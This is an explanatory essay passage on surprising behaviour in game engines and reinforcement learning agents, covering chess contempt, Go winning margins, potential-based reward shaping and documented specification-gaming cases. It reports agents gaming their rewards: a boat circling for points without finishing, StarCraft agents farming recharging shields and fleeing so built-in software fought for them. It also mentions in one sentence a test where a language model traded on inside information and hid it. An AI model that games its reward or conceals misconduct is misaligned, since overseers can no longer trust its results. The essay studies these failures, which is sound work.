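Kasparov was right that Deep Blue did not play like the computers he knew, and a small fix was part of the reason. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin spent months playing against the machine and noting its weaknesses. He noticed that whenever it could open a file, or column, for a rook by exchanging pawns, it did so too early. A rook is more useful on a file with no pawns in its way. Benjamin's fix was to give the machine credit for having the rook in place before the file opened.

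The finished evaluation function treated a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn as half transparent to rooks, and gave a rook behind it about half the value of an open file. Suppose an open file is worth 20 points. A program that gives no points for a blocked file gains 20 by exchanging pawns immediately. If it already gives 10 points for the blocked file, the exchange gains only 10, and other factors can more easily outweigh that gain and lead the program to wait.

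In game 2, Deep Blue's pawn on a4 could have captured on b5 from move 19. The machine had placed both rooks behind that pawn by move 25, but it did not capture until move 36. Until then, Kasparov had to guard against the file opening. Campbell and colleagues write that the half-transparent pawn was critical in this game. They don't report a test with the feature switched off, but the moves closely match the purpose of the repair.

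In this case a fix did produce behaviour that surprised people, though only those outside the team. It is less clear exactly when the team made the fix. According to the forum's summary, Hsu's book discusses the potential open file along with changes that were disputed around game 2, so the team may have adjusted the feature between the two games.

An earlier repair by the same group had gone less smoothly. The evaluation hardware in Deep Thought 2, a predecessor of Deep Blue, could not recognise "bishops of opposite colours", an ending in which each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. Even a side with extra pawns often cannot win such an ending. The team couldn't alter the chip, so they added the missing knowledge in software, a patch they called a band-aid. It slowed the machine and caused many search anomalies at the boundary between software and hardware,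 similar to the trouble Berliner had described between the two stages of a search. The designers kept the patch because they considered the missing features important enough to justify it.

### Kaissa gives away a rook

Twenty years before Kasparov's match, spectators made the opposite mistake and took a sensible move for a bug. Kaissa, a Soviet program and the defending champion, met Duke University's Duchess in the first round of the 1977 World Computer Chess Championship in Toronto. On move 34, Duchess gave check with its queen. The obvious reply was for Kaissa to move its king, but it blocked the check with a rook, which Duchess captured without giving up anything in return. Kaissa lost 14 moves later.

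Most spectators thought that the program had failed, according to ChessBase's *Computer chess pioneer Mikhail Donskoy passes on* (2009). Afterwards the programmers entered the king move to see what Kaissa had against it. The program immediately showed the following line:

1. Black's king steps to g7.
2. White's queen goes to f8, right beside the king, which has to capture it.
3. White's bishop gives check from h6, and Black blocks with a bishop.
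4. White's rook gives check on the back rank and mates two moves later.

None of the spectators had seen the queen sacrifice. The line takes ten plies from the king move to checkmate. In 1972, Kaissa's basic search covered seven plies, after which it followed captures, checks and other forcing moves, with a limit of 30 plies. If the 1977 version worked the same way, it could have found the mate, because White gives check on every move.

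Kaissa's rook sacrifice prevented the mate, though to spectators it looked like one of Berliner's horizon-effect blunders, which only delay a loss. Once the rook left e7, the king could escape to that square, so the queen sacrifice no longer worked. The programmers' test shows only that the king move was worse than giving up the rook. Black had other ways to block the check, and ChessBase does not report how they compared.

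The explanation from the hall had reached print by then. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) reported that the Soviets had reprogrammed their computer a few weeks before the tournament, missed a bug, and lost the game because of it. Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1977* lists a report from the first 1978 issue of the computer magazine *BYTE* subtitled "Where KAISSA Founders on a Bug".

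In the magazine's version, Kaissa lost the game because its programmers made a careless late repair and missed a fault. They may well have changed Kaissa shortly before the tournament, and the new version may have had bugs, but the rook move is not evidence of either. Kaissa was also already a pawn down before the check, so it was in some difficulty even without the rook sacrifice.

The same test separates Kaissa's rook move from Deep Blue's, although both looked equally senseless to an audience. Kaissa played the move its search preferred, and Deep Blue did not. To tell the difference, observers need a log or a programmer willing to put the rejected move back into the machine, because the board doesn't show which move the search preferred.

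### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn early that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line.

A human operator placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the project, recalled that some Go players were so shocked by one of its moves that they thought the operator had made a mistake. Comparing the stone's position with the program's output could easily have ruled this out. The operator had placed the stone correctly, and AlphaGo won the game.

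Dharna and colleagues also obtained a new account from Marc Lanctot, who watched the match with coworkers in DeepMind's London office. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the match to them, paused, taken aback, and said he would not have expected the move in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. They worked at the company that had built AlphaGo, but knowing how the program worked did not tell them why it had chosen this move.

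The case for AlphaGo's shoulder hit is less direct than the case for Kaissa's move. Anyone with a chessboard can check Kaissa's mate in a few minutes, but no comparably short line proves that the shoulder hit was best. The evidence is that AlphaGo won and that strong players later accepted the idea. Silver calls the move brilliant and says it is now part of Go knowledge, though he was not a neutral judge. Lanctot cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players had improved after superhuman Go programs arrived, but this is evidence of the programs' general influence and doesn't test this particular move.

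AlphaGo was working as its designers intended when it played move 37, and no repair was involved. The move was surprising because it departed from the conventions that human players had learned.

### Gandhi's bomb and the peaceful bots

Kaissa and AlphaGo at least played the moves that people talked about. Some well-known stories describe faults or learning that probably never existed.

In *Civilization*, a 1991 strategy game designed by Sid Meier, the player competes against computer-controlled historical leaders, including Gandhi. According to a popular story, each leader had an aggression score, and Gandhi's was 1, the lowest. When a country adopted democracy, the game lowered its leader's score by 2. That should have given Gandhi −1, but the program supposedly stored the score in a byte that could hold only values from 0 to 255, so it wrapped around to 255. Gandhi would then become by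 far the most aggressive leader in the game, just as nuclear weapons were becoming available.

Bytes can wrap around like this, which helps make the story convincing. It would also fit this subject, since a small rule meant to make democracies peaceful would have made the most peaceful leader aggressive. But Meier denied it in his 2020 memoir, writing that the game did not store leaders' traits in the kind of variable that wraps around, and that Gandhi's aggression stayed at 1.

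Meier was writing almost thirty years later, so his memory alone would not settle whether a wrapped number made Gandhi warlike. But the story that it did has weaker support. It seems to have spread only about twenty years after the game came out, with no named programmer who had found the fault. It was probably helped by the fact that any leader with nuclear weapons in the original game, including Gandhi, could threaten the player with them. The designers of *Civilization V* (2010) probably helped it too, by giving Gandhi a very strong preference for nuclear weapons as a joke. Players therefore had real grounds for remembering a warlike Gandhi, but their memories are not evidence of a wrapped number.

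The other story concerns *Quake III Arena*, a 1999 shooting game in which computer-controlled opponents, called bots, can fight each other without human players. An anonymous internet poster claimed that he had left a group of bots fighting on a server for about four years and came back to find them standing still. He concluded they had learned that the best way to survive was not to fight. In the usual telling, they all attacked him when he fired a shot.

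For this to be true, the bots would have needed to learn from their matches and keep what they learned. The bots in the released game chose their actions with rules and settings that the programmers had written, and they did not retrain themselves as they played. After four years of fighting, they would still have the same rules they had on the first day. If the poster really did find motionless bots, a fault in the server or the game is a much more likely explanation than a peace agreement. His only evidence that the bots had learned anything is that they had stopped.

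### What collections of anecdotes can show

Researchers have tried to replace this sort of folklore with curated collections. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna combined several earlier lists of specification gaming into a master list, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection in 2020 about evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions through repeated variation and selection. Researchers in that field had mostly shared such stories informally. Dharna and colleagues followed in August 2026 with their 26 accounts.

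The collections differ in how they check their material. Krakovna invited anyone to submit examples through a form. She wanted a comprehensive list, but only of behaviour that was clearly a hack, not of solutions that were merely poor. Dharna and colleagues obtained 16 of their 26 accounts directly from the scientists involved and took the rest from interviews, papers and other public descriptions, sometimes asking the authors for more details. They separate the researchers' own words from their summaries and list a source for every story. Requiring a first-hand account from someone who had worked on the system would probably exclude both the Gandhi and Quake stories.

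First-hand accounts still need checking. The spectators in Toronto saw Kaissa's move themselves and misunderstood it. Builders have access to the code and logs, but they forget things and have an interest in a good story. Even published cases can become muddled, as the conflicting accounts of the boat-racing agent show.

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible. For example, one agent that circles for points instead of finishing a race disproves the claim that no agent would do so. A reader of Krakovna's post called concrete examples a "proof of concept" for explaining safety problems. A detailed account can also show how a failure came about, which helps other designers look for the same weakness in their own systems.

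We cannot estimate from the collections how often such things happen. That would require knowing how many systems could have misbehaved, including those that did what their builders wanted, and nobody submits stories about those. Dividing the 26 accounts by the more than 100 researchers whose work they represent would be meaningless, because the editors chose the accounts for being surprising. A growing list does not show that specification gaming is becoming more common either, since there may be more researchers, or more people who know where to send their examples.

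Dharna and colleagues go further in their abstract, hoping that the work "demonstrates that the tendency toward unexpected behaviors is commonplace in modern AI". The accounts show that unexpected behaviour has occurred in many kinds of system, from game-playing agents to image generators. "Commonplace" is a claim about frequency, and it may be true, but a selection of surprising cases cannot establish how often such behaviour occurs.

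The editors wanted behaviour that appeared while researchers were pursuing some other aim, so they mostly left out staged tests, such as one in which a language model at a simulated company traded on inside information and then tried to cover it up. This makes the stories better evidence that the behaviour surprised researchers, but it also means the collection is not a representative sample of everything AI systems have done wrong.

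The three collections are also not independent surveys. Lehman and Krakovna co-wrote the 2026 paper with four others, and they describe it as a sequel to Lehman's. The same famous cases tend to appear in more than one collection, so a story found in all three has not necessarily been confirmed three times.

Pan and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate, because they also counted the settings where nothing went wrong. But they designed those settings to study the problem, so five out of nine is not an estimate for ordinary projects. To get one, somebody would have to choose a set of projects before knowing how they turned out, then report on all of them.

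## Draws, winning margins and slow wins in chess and Go engines, 2006 to 2020

Samuel got his checkers program to finish won games by scoring a quick win slightly higher than a slow one. Builders of chess and Go programs later made equally small changes to the value of a draw or of a large victory, which can alter the course of a whole game.

### The price of a draw

A chess engine, the part of a chess program that picks the moves, normally scores a draw as 0, the same as an equal position. This makes sense if the players are equally strong. In *The importance of contempt*, Don described what happened when Komodo, an engine he worked on, used this score against a significantly weaker opponent. Komodo came close to accepting a draw in an early round of a tournament in Leiden, and the team could not intervene.

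The usual fix is contempt, a penalty on draws. The engine subtracts a constant from the draw score and leaves its other scores alone:

draw score = 0 − contempt

Mediocre Chess' *Contempt factor*, a guide to a small engine, uses a penalty of 50, or half a pawn if a pawn is worth 100. Suppose the engine can either repeat the position for a draw or play on in a position that it considers slightly worse for itself:

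| Choice | Score without contempt | Score with a contempt of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the position and draw | 0 | −50 |
| Play on in the worse position | −30 | −30 |

Without contempt, the engine takes the draw, but with contempt it plays on in the worse position, as its builders intended. If playing on were worth −70, it would take the draw with or without contempt. Contempt also makes no difference when the engine can play on with a score above 0, because it would refuse the draw anyway.

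Whether an engine should turn down a draw and play on from a worse position depends on the opponent. Suppose a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. Against an equally strong engine, the worse position might lead to 25 wins, 40 draws and 35 losses in 100 games, an average of 0.45, so the engine should take the draw. Against a weak opponent, it might lead to 50 wins, 30 draws and 20 losses, an average of 0.65, so the engine should play on. The position is the same in both cases, so someone has to enter the opponent's strength.

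Engines can be too willing to accept a draw or too determined to avoid one. Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* cites a 1990 game as an example of too much respect for the opponent. Échec was about four pawns ahead of Mephisto but drew by repetition. The article also cites a game between HIARCS and Alaric to show that avoiding a draw can be dangerous for the stronger program.

Costalba (2012), in *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*, added contempt to the open-source engine Stockfish, calling his version "very crude and very basic". It had no effect unless the user changed the setting from 0. Eight days later, Costalba made the contempt penalty shrink to zero in the endgame, where it seemed harmful. A likely reason is that a weaker opponent has fewer moves left in which to make mistakes. Don also tried phasing out contempt in Komodo, without success. In the same discussion, Critter's author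 advised him to forget about contempt, calling it a gamble and a double-edged sword. He had written a version for his own engine but left it switched off.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned from self-play, can evaluate this gamble more directly because it predicts wins, draws and losses separately. For games that White must win, Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) recommends a draw score of −1, which makes a draw as bad as a loss. Suppose one move wins 30 percent of the time, draws 65 percent and loses 5 percent, while another wins 45 percent, draws 20 percent and loses 35 percent. The first is better in an ordinary game because it averages 0.625 points against 0.55, but the second is better in a game White must win because it wins more often.

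### Rybka and the fifty-move rule

In 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in an online game with three minutes per player. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns had blocked the whole board, then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. This left Rybka ahead in material but with no way to break through the pawns.

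In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As this limit approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to open the position, because that was the only way to avoid the draw. Copeland calls this a serious error. Rybka was also very short of time and missed a later chance to set up a fortress, a defence that the opponent cannot break. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops, and checkmated Rybka after 271 moves.

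Contempt is an obvious possible cause, since Rybka's team used it against human opponents that year. According to ChessBase's *The Dzindzi*, they set it to 60 for a handicap match in July to keep grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili from drawing after losing most of his initial advantage.

But Rybka could have avoided the draw against Nakamura without contempt. Suppose its extra material gave it a score of +250. Quiet moves would keep that score while the fifty-move limit was far away. Once the search reached that limit, quiet moves would score 0, while a pawn push that lost a pawn might still score +150. A contempt of 50 would lower the score of the quiet moves to −50, but the engine would push the pawn either way. The setting could have changed the decision only if Rybka had scored the position after the push between −50 and 0.

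Rybka had avoided a draw in a similar way in a 2007 match against the engine Zappa in Mexico. Doggers, who stood beside the operators during the fourth game, describes it in *What a way to win*. Zappa had a secure fortress but no winning chances. Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw. Zappa's operator declined because he knew that Rybka's score was above 0 and that Rybka would soon have to give up a pawn to keep the game going. Zappa eventually won. This account explains Rybka's avoidance of the draw entirely by its ordinary score.

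Like Rybka, Fritz misjudged blocked positions. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, describes a game against Fritz 7 in which he lost two rooks for less valuable pieces, then blocked the board. The engine made 49 aimless moves and pushed a pawn, then made 48 more and pushed another. The game ended in a draw on move 192. When Mackenzie gave one of the blocked positions to the newer Fritz 9, it still evaluated White as 2.6 pawns ahead after fifteen minutes.

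The most likely cause of Rybka's pawn push is therefore its ordinary evaluation, which overvalued rooks that had nowhere to go. Copeland doesn't give the contempt setting, so contempt may have contributed, but his account makes sense without it. Rybka's handling of the fifty-move rule exposed this fault, since an engine that ignored the rule might have shuffled its pieces until the game was drawn. Lack of time probably made the defeat worse. One forum member in *This has to be a very weak computer NOT the program* suspected that Rybka was searching only a ply or two deep after 180 moves.

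Larry Kaufman, who organised Rybka's handicap matches, wrote in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (2008) that Rybka 3 handled blocked positions much better than earlier versions, especially with high contempt. But the grandmaster Vadim Milov won a game in which the position closed early, even though Rybka's contempt was set to 50.

In that game Rybka had started a pawn down, a handicap that Kaufman valued at about 1.5 pawns. A draw scored at −50 is still better than a position scored at −150, so an engine that is behind can improve its score by blocking the board. Kaufman thought he should have set contempt higher in the handicap games, though he did not know if it would have made a difference.

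### Go programs that win by half a point

In Go, the player with more points wins, whatever the margin. White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second, typically 7.5. Go programs began to use Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. In the original form of this search, the program plays many fast, partly random games from the current position to the end, records who won each one, and simulates more games from the moves that have done well so far. AlphaGo added neural networks to this search but still maximised the chance of winning.

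Suppose such a program has to choose between two moves:

| Move | Wins | Usual winning margin | Usual losing margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points | +1.3 |
| B | 85% | 13.5 points | 10.5 points | +9.9 |

The program plays A. In an ordinary game this is the right choice for a player who wants to win, though it may look slack to people, who tend to count points as they play. If two moves are equally certain to win, the program's goal does not favour the one that keeps more points. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that programs trained with this goal often win by a small margin.

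Baudiš (2011) found that Monte Carlo tree search chose moves poorly when the lead was very large, because the differences between moves were small compared with the noise in its estimates. Suppose the program simulates 1,000 games for each move. In a close game, a good move might win 55 percent of them and a bad one 45 percent. Chance typically shifts each estimate by about 1.6 percentage points, so the program can easily tell the moves apart. With a huge lead, the same moves might win 99.1 and 99.0 percent. Chance now typically shifts each estimate by about 0.3 points, three times the difference between the moves.

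The program can then give away points move after move until its lead is gone. This often happens in handicap games, where the program starts with extra stones against a stronger player. Baudiš remarked that the handicap is in some sense a disadvantage for the computer.

Baudiš studied a fix called dynamic komi, which changes the score of each simulated game before the program records the winner. If the program is about 30 points ahead, it might subtract 28 points from its own margin, so that a simulated game counts as a win only if the program finishes more than 28 points ahead. The good move might now win 55 percent of the simulated games and the slack move 35 percent, so the program can distinguish them again. It can reduce the adjustment as the game goes on to return to playing for the actual result. Baudiš's thesis, *MCTS se sdílením informací*, reports that dynamic komi improved the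 results of his program Pachi against other programs.

The drawback is that the program temporarily plays for a goal that isn't in the rules. If the adjustment is too large, the program may start a risky fight to win by 30 points when it could safely have won by 20. If the adjustment changes during a search, the program also compares results it recorded under different goals.

Rewarding the margin directly would remove the need for an adjustment, but the SAI paper explains that this should weaken play, because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. In the table, a program that maximised its average margin would choose B and lose 15 games in 100 instead of 3.

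Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tested this on a 9×9 board. They trained a program to predict the final margin instead of the winner. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, despite being clearly ahead several times. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin so aggressively that it lost. It also won only 15.5 percent of its games against a version of SAI rated about 3500. The reward would be expected to cause this overreaching, but it may not explain all of the program's weakness, because this was a single training run that stopped improving early.

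KataGo, which researchers later learned to attack, uses a compromise. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, kept the reward for winning, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and added a smaller term for the score:

score term = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the program expected at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. Wu wanted the program to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps.

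With c at 0.4, the score term stays between −0.4 and +0.4, so even the narrowest win is worth more than any loss. The curve is steepest around the expected margin and flattens on both sides, which encourages the program to take likely small gains without pursuing an improbably large win.

Suppose the two moves in the table are played on a 19×19 board, the program expects to win by 5 points, and the margins are exact. Move A then has a total value of about 0.89 and B about 0.76, so KataGo also plays A. But if B won 95 percent of the time, its total would rise to about 0.99. KataGo would then choose B even though A wins 97 percent of the time, risking two more losses in 100 games to win by 12 more points.

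### Won endings that drag on

Leela Chess Zero was slow to finish games for much the same reason. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user of version 0.24.1 complained that it sacrificed pieces for nothing in won endings, and played well and won only when the fifty-move limit was near. To the user, the engine seemed to be torturing its opponent.

Leela had learned from wins, draws and losses, so it scored checkmate in five moves no higher than checkmate in forty. If many moves are almost certain to win, tiny errors in its estimates can decide which one it plays. Extra pieces have no value of their own, so the engine can give one away without lowering its chance of winning. Close to the fifty-move limit, more delay would lead to a draw, so the moves that make progress finally score higher. Rybka had also changed its play near the limit, but it had wrongly evaluated its position as winning,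 while Leela's evaluation was correct.

Dietrich Kappe replied in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a thread started by the user 123, that Leela's endgame results were quite good but its aesthetics were not. As long as Leela still won, taking longer to do so was a fault only for people who wanted to watch or learn from the ending.

An earlier fix may have added to the delay. An endgame tablebase lists the correct result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. A member of the forum thread *Leela endgame training?* wrote that, as far as he understood, the developers had started using five-piece tablebases in training. When a training game reached five pieces, the tablebase result replaced the result of the moves that followed, so that the network would not learn from endgame blunders.

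Another member of that discussion called the aimless moves a side effect of this change. This is plausible because, in the original training games, a position close to checkmate would probably have won more often than one where the engine still had time to make a mistake. With tablebase results, both counted as certain wins. The same member said that the new networks converted these endings better than earlier ones had at a similar stage of training, so the change may have improved the results while making the play look worse. The change cannot fully explain the aimless moves, because the basic reward didn't favour quick wins either.

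The developers later added an output called the moves-left head, which predicts how many plies remain in the game (Haque 2021). Kappe said it was used to steer the engine towards quicker results. Suppose two moves both have a 99 percent chance of winning, but one game is predicted to last 20 more plies and the other 80. A small bonus for the shorter game is enough to decide between them, and like Samuel's deduction, it has to stay small. Samuel's program could count the plies in its search, but Leela has to estimate them because the end of the game is often too far away to search.

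An engine that uses tablebases during play can also give up pieces for a good reason. Suppose White has a king, rook, bishop and two pawns against a king and one pawn. With Shannon's piece values, White is 9 points ahead. If White's rook takes the last black pawn, Black's king will recapture it, leaving White only 5 points ahead. But only five pieces will remain, and if the tablebase lists the new position as a win, the engine can score it higher than any material advantage, say +100, so it gives up the rook.

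This sacrifice is sound, though it looks like a fault, as long as the tablebase takes the fifty-move rule into account. If it doesn't, the engine could give up its rook for a theoretical win that takes too long and ends in a draw. A tablebase that stores only wins, draws and losses can also bring back Samuel's problem, because it scores all wins the same.

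## Extra rewards that changed what agents learned, 1998 to 2026

Samuel's deduction and Leela's moves-left output were adjustments for choosing between moves with almost equal scores. The extra rewards in reinforcement learning systems are often larger, and a larger reward can make an unintended behaviour earn the most reward overall.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle, then wanted it to ride to a goal while staying upright. An agent that begins with random actions would rarely reach the goal by accident, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal.

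In the first experiments, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received an extra reward for approaching the goal but no penalty for riding away. This fix caused the agent to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the other half. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the experimenters' explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

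In this invented example, an agent rides a bicycle around a one-way loop from A through B, C and D and back to A. A is 30 metres from the goal, B and D are 20 metres away, and C is 10 metres away. At C, the agent can leave the loop and ride to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9.

With no extra reward, riding from A to the goal is worth 0.9² × 5, or 4.05, and circling is worth nothing. If the builder adds a reward of 2 for every leg that brings the bicycle closer to the goal, riding straight there is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × (2 + 5), or about 9.47. The first lap of the loop is worth only 3.8, and each later lap adds about 66 percent as much as the one before. Circling forever is therefore worth about 11.05, more than riding to the goal, so the agent never leaves the loop.

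### Rewards that cancel

Subtracting 2 for every leg that leads away from the goal would be an obvious repair. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general form of this repair that also works with discounting. The builder gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

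F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential works rather like height on a hill, because the agent earns reward for climbing and pays it back on the way down.

In the bicycle example, let the potential be −2 for every 10 metres between the bicycle and the goal. That gives −6 at A, −4 at B and D, −2 at C, and 0 at the goal. The extra rewards are then:

| Leg | Original extra reward | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
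|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +2 | +2 | +2.4 |
| B to C | +2 | +2 | +2.2 |
| C to D | 0 | −2 | −1.6 |
| D to A | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |
| C to goal | +2 | +2 | +2.0 |

Without discounting, the four legs of the loop add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. With γ at 0.9 they don't add up to zero, and it may look as if circling still pays. To see why it doesn't, write out the discounted extra rewards for any route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

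[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way, so after n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero if the route goes on forever, and is zero if the route ends at the goal, because the goal's potential is zero. Either way, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

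From A, this comes to 6 for every route. Riding to the goal is now worth 4.05 + 6, or 10.05, and circling forever is worth 6. The difference is 4.05, as it was before the builder added anything.

By the same argument, every policy's value from state s changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), in the notation of Klassen's slides. The best policy therefore remains the best, and a nearly best policy remains nearly the best.

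According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), a reward change that is neither potential-based nor a simple rescaling may lead to a worse policy unless the builder knows more about the task. Such changes don't always do harm. For example, the coin in the corridor game was not potential-based, but it was harmless when it was worth only 0.1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the 1999 result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

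The theorem holds for any potential, so the builder still has to choose a useful one. Learning would be easy if each state's potential equalled the value of the best policy from that state. But a builder who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80 percent of the time. They set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away had a potential of −10.

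In another of their grids, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. They used the potential

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags the agent has collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 20, the potential rises from −18 with no flags to −14 with one and −10 with two. The state includes the number of flags, so going back to an old flag does not raise the potential again. This is a safe way to reward intermediate achievements, which is what most of the builders in this section were trying to do.

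### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the original reward. If that reward is a poor proxy, shaping also preserves the bad behaviour that the proxy rewards.

The theorem doesn't promise faster learning either. Some agents store a Q-value, an estimate of future reward, for each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such an agent makes the same updates whether it receives potential-based rewards or starts with Q-values based on the potential. The potential is thus a first guess about which states are good. If a wall stands between the bicycle and the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance is a misleading guess that the agent has to unlearn.

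The extra rewards also may not fully cancel when practice runs stop after a fixed time, because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the agent is when the run stops. With γ at 1, the bicycle ends with 4 points of extra reward if the run stops at C and none if it stops at A. The agent could therefore learn to be near the goal when time runs out, unless the builder sets the final potential to zero.

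Many builders design rewards without starting from the theorem. Booth, Knox and colleagues write that experts typically design dense rewards, which give the agent frequent feedback, through ad hoc trial and error. If repeating a loop of actions earns extra reward, a builder who works this way may discover it only after the agent has.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the most famous profitable loop, which an agent learned in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game was part of OpenAI's internal benchmark of racing games. The agent's reward was the game's own score, although some accounts suggest that the loop came from an added reward.

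The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, and the researchers assumed that a high-scoring player would also finish.

The boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than human players' scores. A boat could not score as much by completing the course normally, so training the agent to earn more points would not have sent it to the finish line.

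Krakovna and colleagues say that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, and that this changed the best policy from racing to circling. In OpenAI's account, however, the points were part of the game, and the researchers did not add them to help the agent learn. The targets may have encouraged human players along the way, which could be why "shaping reward" seemed to fit. The circling resulted from treating the score as a measure of racing, not from an engineering fix.

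For the same reason, potential-based shaping could not have solved the problem. If the original reward is the game score and circling scores higher than finishing, the theorem guarantees that circling will still earn more after shaping.

Dharna and colleagues call *CoastRunners* an Atari game and mention it alongside the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games for training agents. OpenAI's post shows a web game and doesn't mention Atari. The researchers ran the game in Universe, OpenAI's software for training and measuring agents.

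OpenAI does not report a repair. Clark and Amodei suggested three possible approaches:

- The agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race.
- People could judge its attempts. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough.
- It could learn from many similar games that a race is usually something to finish.

They did not report trying any of these on the boat, and they warned that the third could fail too. An agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road is never serious. Human feedback can also fail, as it did when the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

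Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is plausible, because circling scores well only if the targets are close together and return soon enough. A builder who had read the scoring rules without studying the map could easily have missed the loop.

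### Two ways to avoid a StarCraft battle

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to test whether agents can cooperate. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the agents have to coordinate their attacks to defeat the enemy.

To guide the agents, the designers rewarded them for reducing the enemy's hit points or shield points. This worked badly against the Protoss, one of the game's races, because Protoss shields recharge. In a new account published by Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan says the agents passed up chances to eliminate Protoss units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

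Suppose an enemy unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and agents earn a reward of 1 for each point of damage. If they kill it at once, they earn 150. If they first strip its shield and let it recover ten times, they earn 650 for the same kill.

In this case an added reward did cause the behaviour, and for the same reason as with the bicycle. The agents gained reward for progress but lost none when the progress was undone. A potential-based version could have set the potential to the negative of the enemy's combined remaining hit points and shield points. Without discounting, the agents would have lost as much reward for every shield point that recharged as they had gained by removing it. The researchers patched the exploit, but the published account does not explain how.

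In the other SMAC case, according to Jakob Foerster, who also worked on SMAC, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. Control then passed to the opponent software built into *StarCraft II*, which Foerster describes as pretty competent, and the agents received the reward for its fighting. He recalls that the team saw the reward rise during training and thought the agents were learning to win, until they looked at the behaviour.

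The team changed the simulator's boundary logic so that the built-in software could no longer take over. Either this change or a reward penalty for leaving the area might have stopped the agents from leaving, but only the change to the simulator removed the substitute fighter.

No extra reward caused the agents to leave. Foerster says these experiments did not use reward shaping, and the team did want its side to win, but the reward did not depend on which agents fought. This case fits Krakovna and colleagues' broad sense of "specification", which includes the training environment, better than the narrow one.

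There is no good evidence that either repair led to the other exploit, because the two accounts of the order of events are hard to reconcile. Dharna and colleagues say that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched the shield exploit. Foerster places the escape from the control area in the first experiments, before any shaping.

### Camping in NetHack

In the two StarCraft cases, the researchers could reward victory. Ascension, which is how a player wins NetHack, was too rare to use as a reward, so builders used the game score instead, and many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge stayed on the early levels.

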